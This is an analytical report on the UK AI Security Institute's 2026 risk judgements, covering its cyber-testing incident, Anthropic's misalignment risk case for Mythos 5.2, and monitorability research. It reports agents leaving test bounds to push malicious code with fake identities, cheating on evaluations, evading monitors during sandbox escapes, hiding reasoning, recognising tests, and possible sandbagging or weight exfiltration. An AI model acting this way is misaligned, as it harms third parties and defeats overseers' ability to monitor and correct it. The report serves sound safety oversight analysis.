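AISI came closer to judging the overall danger on 29 November 2026. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) set out concerns about the course of AI development. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne, the MP who had asked about AI at that hearing, published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

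De Zoete and Burnikell begin their case by noting that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up their work. It is highly uncertain how far this will go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and no reliable evidence shows that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. De Zoete and Burnikell conclude that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which could cause significant harm. They say they are "highly uncertain" about this.

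Some news coverage made AISI sound more definite. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributed to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after he has finished quoting.

The conclusion goes beyond a capability result, but it is not a risk estimate. "Could" fits a chance of 1 percent or 90 percent, "on the current course" gives no date, and "significant" might mean a costly accident or the end of civilisation.

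De Zoete and Burnikell could also have expressed their uncertainty as a wide range. If they had written "between 2 and 40 percent within ten years" (an invented example), Burnham would have known that they considered the danger significant but far from inevitable.

Although the warning included no numerical estimate of the risk, Burnham cited it when he called for an international agreement on AI, with principles that include human control and independent checks on developers. A general warning can be enough to start negotiations, but it is less useful for deciding how much to give up for safety. A government might spend £1 billion on defences against a 1 percent risk of disaster, yet want much stronger evidence before pressing for a halt to development.

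It is also hard to tell how independently AISI reached this judgement. Much of the evidence concerns what happens inside the companies, such as how much of their research AI does and how much faster they now work. AISI says it has privileged access to developers' approaches, while the New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both may be true if the access is partial. Burnham told the committee that some people in the leading companies also believed governments needed to intervene. AISI may agree with them because it examined the evidence itself, or because it got most of it from them.

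Eight weeks before the letter, Irving (2026), a former member of AISI's leadership, published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, which put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent and called for a pause in development. This is a personal estimate, not AISI's. Irving disclaims any precision and uses the figure partly to show that basic disputes about AI's future and safety remain unresolved.

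Officials could not do much with this figure as a calculation, because it cannot be traced to particular test results, and someone who knew nothing about AI might also choose 50 percent. But it shows how wide a range of opinion the letter's cautious wording could cover.

### Likelihood ratings elsewhere in government

British officials often rate the likelihood of events. In the annual report that describes AISI's work, DSIT rated the unplanned loss of a research-intensive university as "possible", with a "high" impact. It rated outages of public online services lasting days or weeks as "very likely". An AI catastrophe is not among the ten principal risks DSIT listed at the end of that year, but the list covers threats to DSIT's own objectives, not to the whole country.

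The National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies that could strike Britain, would be a more natural place for such a rating. For each emergency, officials describe a bad but plausible scenario, place its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent, and score its impact separately. They already rate cyberattacks on infrastructure this way, and AI could make such attacks more likely.

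Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 edition of the register gave AI itself a likelihood band, so AISI had no rating to supply. The 2023 edition treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-running problem that the register does not score, and the 2025 edition left chronic risks to a separate document. The Cabinet Office compiles the register and is now AISI's parent department, so the people who know how to assign likelihoods and the people who test models work for the same organisation.

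The government also has some of the data that an estimate would need. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Such counts are rough, because victims may have become better at recognising AI or more willing to report it, but they are some evidence of how many attacks occur. DSIT puts the total cost of cyberattacks to the British economy at nearly £15 billion a year. The cyber security centre has also advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, but it did not give a probability.

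In February 2026 DSIT was asked in a parliamentary question how adequate it considered current risk modelling for frontier AI. In reply, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to AISI's work with the national security community, government experts and companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That work may include an unpublished probability estimate, since AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. If so, ministers may be better informed than their public statements suggest, but nobody without access to the estimate can question its assumptions or compare it with later events.

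## What British cyber testing cost and why it was paused in 2026

AISI's July 2026 research briefing, *More compute, more capability*, measured how much a model's score rises when testers spend more on running it. Later that month, some models in a British cyber test began acting against real people, and AISI had to pause its riskiest tests. Both events are relevant to what a government would have to pay for if it wanted its own estimate of the danger.

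### How success rises with the budget

Testers usually stop a model at one token limit and record a single score. AISI raised the limit in stages and tracked how the score changed. It used its own suite of narrow cyber tasks, such as finding hidden data, along with public benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

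On the cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. On the software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent.

AISI also calculated time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete 80 percent of the time, measured in the hours they would take a skilled person.

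| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the frontier, cyber tasks | About 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | About 14 hours (50 million tokens) |
| Time horizon of one recent model, cyber tasks | About 40 minutes (2.5 million tokens) | About 4 hours (50 million tokens) |
| Taking over the 32-step simulated company network | No model succeeded (under 30 million tokens) | Some models succeeded (30 million tokens or more) |

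An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by itself, uses tokens at every step, whether it is reading files, planning, trying something, or recovering from a failure. Longer tasks have more steps, and AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the tester records a failure even if the agent was making progress. Testers can also use tokens on several separate attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

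If the success rate is still climbing when the money runs out, the score is a lower limit on what the model can do in that test, but not on harm, because AISI acknowledges that the simulated networks lack some of the security of real ones. In July 2026 AISI also reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Success through cheating is poor evidence of hacking skill, so someone has to read the records of the runs before anyone relies on the score.

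Extra tokens didn't help on the healthcare benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Advice on growing a pathogen may be more like the healthcare questions, since a model can't check a laboratory step by itself, but AISI's briefing doesn't include a test of this.

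### Estimates from a smaller budget

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security testing company Irregular, published in March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. If a small institute tests this model with 2 million tokens and treats the result as a criminal gang's chance of success, but gangs use 50 million, its estimate of expected harm will be six times too low. The error grows if the institute also uses the test to guess how many gangs will attack, because a method that works 30 percent of the time should attract more of them.

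Criminals can easily afford the larger budget. In the March study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Even at $60 a run, an attacker who succeeded 30 percent of the time would spend an average of $200 on model use per success. A real attack has other costs, but a gang hoping for a $100,000 ransom has little reason to stop at 2 million tokens, and a hostile state has even less.

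The shortfall also distorts forecasts. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. That difference would cut a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three. An institute that kept its limit fixed to save money would underestimate each new model by more than the last, and couldn't tell this from its scores.

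Methods of correcting for a small token budget aren't reliable yet. In the March study, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the example above, each doubling adds roughly five points, so the model would reach about 35 percent with 100 million tokens. But an institute that had tested only at 2 million tokens wouldn't know how many points each doubling adds, and that number differs between models. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It has also released a free tool that stops testing where an estimate is precise and continues where it is uncertain. For now, an institute with little money should probably report "at least 5 percent" in a case like this and set the upper end of its range well above that.

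The cost of running the models looks manageable for AISI. The July study analysed 78 of AISI's narrow cyber tasks. At the March average of $10 per attempt, ten attempts at each would cost about $7,800 per model, a tiny fraction of the institute's budget. A week-long task that used a billion tokens per attempt would cost up to $1,200 each time at the rate of the most expensive March run, so ten attempts at each of 50 such tasks could cost $600,000 per model. AISI could afford that for a few important models. In July, however, it turned out to lack adequate control over where its agents could go and what they were doing there.

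### The incident of July 2026

To compare an existing simulated network with a new one, AISI ran seven models against them between 25 and 28 July, for a total of 122 runs. The developers' cyber filters were off and the agents had open internet access, because AISI wanted to find the models' full ability and a capable human attacker would also have the internet. Both choices were common practice.

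On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They then reviewed the records by hand and with automated scans. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 actions outside their task on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

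In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs an error in the instructions made the task seem unsolvable within the rules, although agents also went out of bounds in runs without this error. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI (2026) they did not explain how the agents could use the internet. No system was monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it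 did not revisit this judgement quickly enough.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing, a technical barrier between the agents and the public internet. The criticism seems fair. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, which none of them tried to break into, but it had not given strangers on the internet the same protection. It also had expertise in sandboxing that had not changed how it set up this test. In March 2026 it had published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, and in April it reported that an agent inside one had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

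The incident also affects what the test results mean. An agent that wrongly believes a task is impossible may give up on the intended route, which lowers its score. Some agents left accounts and files on a public website, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's model had left behind. Success rates are calculated as if each attempt starts afresh, so if earlier attempts help later ones, ten attempts provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

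The testing did give AISI evidence about how models behave that did not come from a developer. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, about 3 percent. These rates don't measure how likely either model is to misbehave in ordinary use, because most of the actions came from one connected line of activity, the filters were off, and AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI said it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

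### The pause and the partial resumption

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them.

AISI said it would build detailed network controls into its simulated networks, as it already had in all its other evaluations, and give agents internet access only when staff could justify it. It also promised live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. Finally, it said it would redesign its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and check that agents could solve each task by the intended route.

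On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that the three changes were in place and that most evaluations could resume that week. It called this the first phase of the work. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) set the standard that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

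If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by more than a third during a nine-week pause. If they double closer to every three months, they grow by about 60 percent. An estimate based on July's results would have been out of date by October. The pause also covered the tests that matter most for estimating catastrophic risk, which measure the most dangerous abilities with the fewest restrictions.

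AISI continued some of its work on the problem. On 28 September it published a test of whether models attempt this kind of attack on software projects inside a simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so more often than the company's earlier models. Testing in a simulation is safer because it puts no real maintainer at risk, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently.

Tighter controls may also lower the scores. An attacker can download tools and look things up, so an agent tested without internet access may fail at tasks it could do for an attacker. An institute can avoid this by copying the useful parts of the internet into a closed environment, but its engineers then have to build and update the copy. Otherwise, the institute has to treat its results as lower limits on the agent's abilities because of the missing internet access as well as the token budget.

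### Similar incidents at developers and contractors

AISI was not unusually careless. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the public internet during tests that were supposed to run offline. The made-up name of a target matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testing, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. That review could affect governments too, because a developer worried about a tester's security has a reason to offer it a more restricted model.

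Anthropic had four incidents of its own, all in evaluations that one outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. Finding them shows how much work monitoring can be. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It did not notice until August, while preparing material for METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, that it had missed a set of records containing the fourth. It then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The wider search found nothing else as severe. Most institutes will never have that many records, but they will also have far fewer people and less computing power to review them.

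Smaller testers have the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents being evaluated by another organisation, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff. The agents did not reach any private data. The same month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had moved training and testing into offline environments, used its strongest models to look for ways out, and then resumed frontier training.

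OpenAI can spread the cost of such defences over its whole business. A government institute has to pay for them out of its testing budget, or borrow help as AISI did from the National Cyber Security Centre. Countries setting up a small institute could easily budget for testers and tokens but overlook the need for network engineers, people on call to stop a run at night, and somebody senior enough to cancel a test when a new model makes the old precautions inadequate. AISI detected the July incident through its general security monitoring, up to three days after the activity began. An institute without a security team might have learned of it from the software maintainer.

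## Claude Mythos 5.2: the developer's risk rating and the British tests

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the second update to the model that caused most of the problems in AISI's July tests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it) as "low". AISI tested the model before its release and published findings on 2 December. The findings weaken the part of Anthropic's case about catching a model that misbehaves, but AISI did not publish its own risk rating.

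### What "low" means

Anthropic has rated this kind of risk in words since at least 2025. In a pilot report that year, it argued that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was very low but not negligible, according to METR (2025), which reviewed the report. The company still used "very low" in February 2026 but raised the rating to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It kept that rating for Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

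Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives the reason for the change. The company had become less certain after its models attacked real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes those incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

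Greater uncertainty can raise the best guess, or it can raise only the highest plausible figure. To use invented numbers, Anthropic's best guess might have risen from 0.1 to 1 percent, or it might have stayed at 0.1 percent while the highest plausible figure rose to 3 percent. A government would want to know which happened, but an official could not tell from the executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, which gives neither a probability nor a time period for the word "low".

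The rating is also easy to misstate. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 because the executive summary gave the risk as "low" and the body gave it as "very low". Seven weeks later, Anthropic deliberately raised the rating from "very low" to "low", and most of the press coverage led with the change.

### The argument behind the rating

The full argument is in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic treats its assessments of later models mainly as updates to that report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, calls the November assessment a "delta" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The August report's case on misalignment consists of eight claims. Broadly, a catastrophe would need a model that can do serious harm unnoticed, is inclined to do so, and gets past the company's defences. Anthropic considers each of these improbable to some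 degree.

On ability, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning skill at doing things without detection.

On inclination, it expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It then considers severe misalignment that it has not discovered. This could be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour nearly everywhere, or context-dependent, appearing only in certain situations. Anthropic considers the pervasive kind very unlikely, on four grounds:

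- its experience with earlier models;
- its experience with training processes that staff deliberately designed to be adversarial;
- a review of the training that these particular models received;
- its alignment assessment, which includes behavioural tests and inspection of the model's internal workings.

For the context-dependent kind it claims only that the expected harm is low.

Each of the four grounds alone supports no more than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining them, which works well only if they would fail for different reasons. If three checks would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in four, and they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 64. But if a single cause can make all three fail, such as a model behaving well whenever a situation looks like a test, they could all miss it one time in four. The alignment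 assessment and experience with earlier models both rely on observed behaviour, so this worry applies to at least two of the four grounds.

Anthropic thinks its defences would likely prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, but rates this only "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment. It is more worried about models working inside the company than about customers' use. One concern is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse than it could across many tasks, for instance in safety research. Another is irreversible harm, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server.

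Anthropic's internal monitoring includes automated reviews of what its models have already done. The company also has measures that can stop an action beforehand: sandboxes, classifiers that block dangerous steps, human review of code changes, and security around the weights. A review after the event may be enough for damage that staff can undo, but it does much less against irreversible harm, which is presumably why Anthropic assesses the two separately.

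The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered enough threat scenarios and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model. Anthropic also acknowledges that it may have underestimated the models' covert capabilities or their evaluation awareness, and that dangerous traits might appear suddenly as models grow.

### Evidence from monitoring and sandboxes

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that internal monitoring had caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. It found no sandbagging and no overtly malicious actions. This evidence is useful, and no outside tester could have collected it. But the percentage excludes unmonitored work and anything the monitors failed to recognise. A rate of 0.01 percent would also amount to 10,000 cases in a hypothetical total of 100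 million responses.

The quality of the monitors is hard to judge from outside. In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and later corrected it to make clear that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system. Readers of the first version had no way to know this.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.2 would reach outside a sandbox that staff had deliberately weakened. The model used outside files or credentials in 3.1 percent of scenarios, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 (3.3 percent) and far less than Mythos 5 (39 percent). This kind of behavior had just caused real trouble. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) gave the improvement as much prominence as the model's new skills. How far the improvement carries over to ordinary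 use depends on whether the model behaved well because of its training or because it had noticed the test.

### What AISI tested

AISI had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI's December publication, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), covers models from several developers. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the publication, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

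One such property is that models need to write out their working on hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less a monitor can learn from reading its reasoning.

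AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because AISI had instructed the models to hide something, these results provide little evidence of how often a model would do so unprompted.

In the test most relevant to Anthropic's rating, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes without being caught by a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of its attempts, while earlier models had stayed below 15 percent. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Another model, identified only by AISI's code name DERWENT, succeeded in 32 percent of its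 attempts.

AISI's 45 percent and Anthropic's 3.1 percent are compatible, because a model can be skilled at something and seldom do it. Anthropic measured how often the model went outside a sandbox on its own initiative, and AISI measured how often it could do so undetected when asked. But Anthropic's argument relies partly on the models lacking covert skill and partly on its monitors catching them, and AISI's results suggest that both assumptions are getting weaker with each generation. Anthropic has noticed the same trend. It described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and completing hidden side tasks, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

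It is uncertain how much this should change the rating, because AISI used its own simulated sandboxes and monitor. Anthropic's defences may be considerably better, especially where the monitors can also read the model's reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, although it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work.

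### A model that expects to be tested

AISI reported that in another pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is a serious problem for inferring the model's ordinary behaviour from its behaviour under test.

Suppose testers run 100 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. If it never suspected a test, the testers could be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than about 3 percent of the time in similar situations. If it suspected a test in 96 of them, only four scenarios show how it acts when it suspects nothing. A model that misbehaved half the time in such situations would still behave well in all four about one time in 16. The other 96 results would still be good evidence of how the model behaves when it suspects a test, but it may not suspect one when a customer makes an ordinary request.

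The 96 percent figure could overstate the problem, since a model can consider that it might be in a test, dismiss the idea and behave as normal. Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined records from an automated audit, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43 percent of the records, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures.

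cheema credits Anthropic with measuring evaluation awareness but complains that it offers little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour, neither its direction nor its size. The direction isn't obvious. A model might behave better because it thinks testers are watching, or worse because it thinks that nobody real can get hurt. If the effect turned out to be small, the 96 percent would matter much less.

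Anthropic and AISI have already run into this problem, after the July incident. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. In October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside a separate investigation by AISI. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported. The risk has fallen if training is responsible, but it may not have if the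 models were recognising the evaluation.

Evaluation awareness affects both Anthropic's tests and the government's, but Anthropic has better ways of dealing with it. It can inspect the model's internal activity, which requires the weights, and look at how the model behaves in real work. An institute without that access can still make its tests more realistic, or run the same scenario with and without hints that it is a test and compare the results. But it can only guess about cases where the model suspects a test without mentioning it. As models get better at recognising tests, a government therefore learns less from its own testing, and the developer's private records become more valuable.

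### What an outsider could check

Outside testers can check some of Anthropic's claims, at least if they have early access, but other claims depend on facts that only the company has.

| Part of the argument | What an outside tester could check | What rests on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| Covert ability | How well a model evades monitors in a simulation | The abilities of models it uses only internally |
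| Inclination to misbehave | Behaviour in the tester's own scenarios | Behaviour in real work, and readings of internal activity |
| Training | Very little | What the model trained on, and what behaviour the training rewarded |
| Internal use | Very little | How many agents run, with what permissions, and on which tasks |
| Monitoring | How well a comparable monitor performs | How much activity the monitors cover, and what staff do about alerts |
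| Threat scenarios | Whether the published list leaves anything out | Whatever the company redacts |

The August report shows how much the second kind of fact can matter. Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that it has no plans to sell. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses that the company reported, including one case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic had also let its graders see the models' written reasoning quite often during training. A model may then learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over 11 months.

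Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, but AISI could have tested the finished model for months without discovering most of it. Several of these lapses bear on Anthropic's knowledge of its own training or its monitoring of its own agents, two of the main grounds for the rating.

Careful reading of the published documents can reveal gaps even without access to the model. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, tested no models for its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It compared the Mythos 5 card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the documentation is. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 was low, though he called such marginal ratings "ultimately a function of vibes".

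### How independent the British work was

AISI chose the question, designed and ran the tests, and published its own interpretation. In May it had already set out its concerns about the loss of oversight, so it was not just working through Anthropic's list of dangers. It was close to fully independent in its choice of scenarios and its testing. But it did not use the results to estimate the probability of harm or say whether Anthropic's "low" rating was right.

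AISI would have struggled to estimate the chance that a model like Mythos 5.2 sabotages something important inside Anthropic, because it would need to know how many agents the company runs, what they can access and how many of their actions are monitored. AISI also depended on Anthropic for access to the model, and Anthropic had kept the previous version, Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing.

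AISI could still have given conditional estimates, such as the chance of undetected sabotage in a year if Anthropic's monitors were as good as the one in AISI's test, and the chance if they were ten times better. Officials could then have seen how much the rating depends on the quality of the monitors, which only Anthropic knows, and asked the company for that information.

### Outside reviews of developers' risk reports

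METR has published full reviews of two Anthropic reports on sabotage risk. The first review, in October 2025, covered the report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR (2025) the unredacted report, an internal review by a team that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The second review, in March 2026, covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again had the unredacted report, along with a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also assessed whether the company's redactions were reasonable, which matters because readers of the public version can't judge what is missing.

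Anthropic's later risk reports cover more dangers, and METR reviewed them in parts. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk was very low. For this review, METR also had non-public materials. In October, METR published its review of the misalignment section of the August report, on which the Mythos 5.2 rating builds. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

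METR had less information for the review most relevant here than for the pilot a year earlier, even though Anthropic had raised its risk rating in the meantime. Jurkovic and colleagues expect better terms in future because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators. Anthropic also included a review by Claude in the August report. Claude's review may find errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly an outside check.

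All of these reviews are the least independent kind of assessment. METR went further by writing its own report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind. The report covers the risks from AI that developers use internally, where a tester with only the finished model is at the greatest disadvantage. METR has no legal powers and got this access because the four companies agreed to give it. AISI does not appear to have published anything comparable, even though it has government backing and probably a much larger budget.

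## How British testers lost early access in September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to British testers. It then emerged that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. AISI had no legal power to insist on early access. If Anthropic had finished the next version, Mythos 5.2, two months earlier, AISI would probably not have tested that before release either.

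### From the release of Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. It had given the model to American organisations similar to AISI for testing, but not to AISI itself, Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Anthropic had never left AISI out before. Anthropic said in its announcement that only some US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI continued to work closely with industry, including Anthropic, Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

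At this point the loss of access could have been one company's decision. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release on 3 September, even though OpenAI classes that model's cyber capability as "critical". Another possible cause, according to eWeek, is that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after its models attacked real systems in the summer.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff lacked access to its model.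 Neither company would comment.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the reversal, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The change applied to Google DeepMind as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic. It allowed the companies to share models with AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but did not require them to.

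### Which models went untested, and for how long

| Model | Release date | British testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld, but not confirmed by the companies |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Tested before release |

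Only the gap for Mythos 5.1 is well established. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the White House request to the three models of 22 September, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded when asked to confirm the link.

The 17-day figure understates the delay because it is counted from the first press report rather than the release. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days. If AISI had received it the next morning and taken the EU code's 20 business days, it would have finished on Friday 6 November, three days before Anthropic released the next version.

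### The American explanation

A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it let partners have the models. This makes some sense for models that are good at finding software flaws, because US agencies would want time to repair the flaws in their own systems before anyone else could use the models to find them. The White House was already weighing the cyber risks of more capable models after a series of incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report.

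The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". But eWeek pointed out that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 earlier in the year, even though Anthropic had limited the model to selected US organisations after a government review. AISI also tested Astra in early September. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the government had applied it unevenly.

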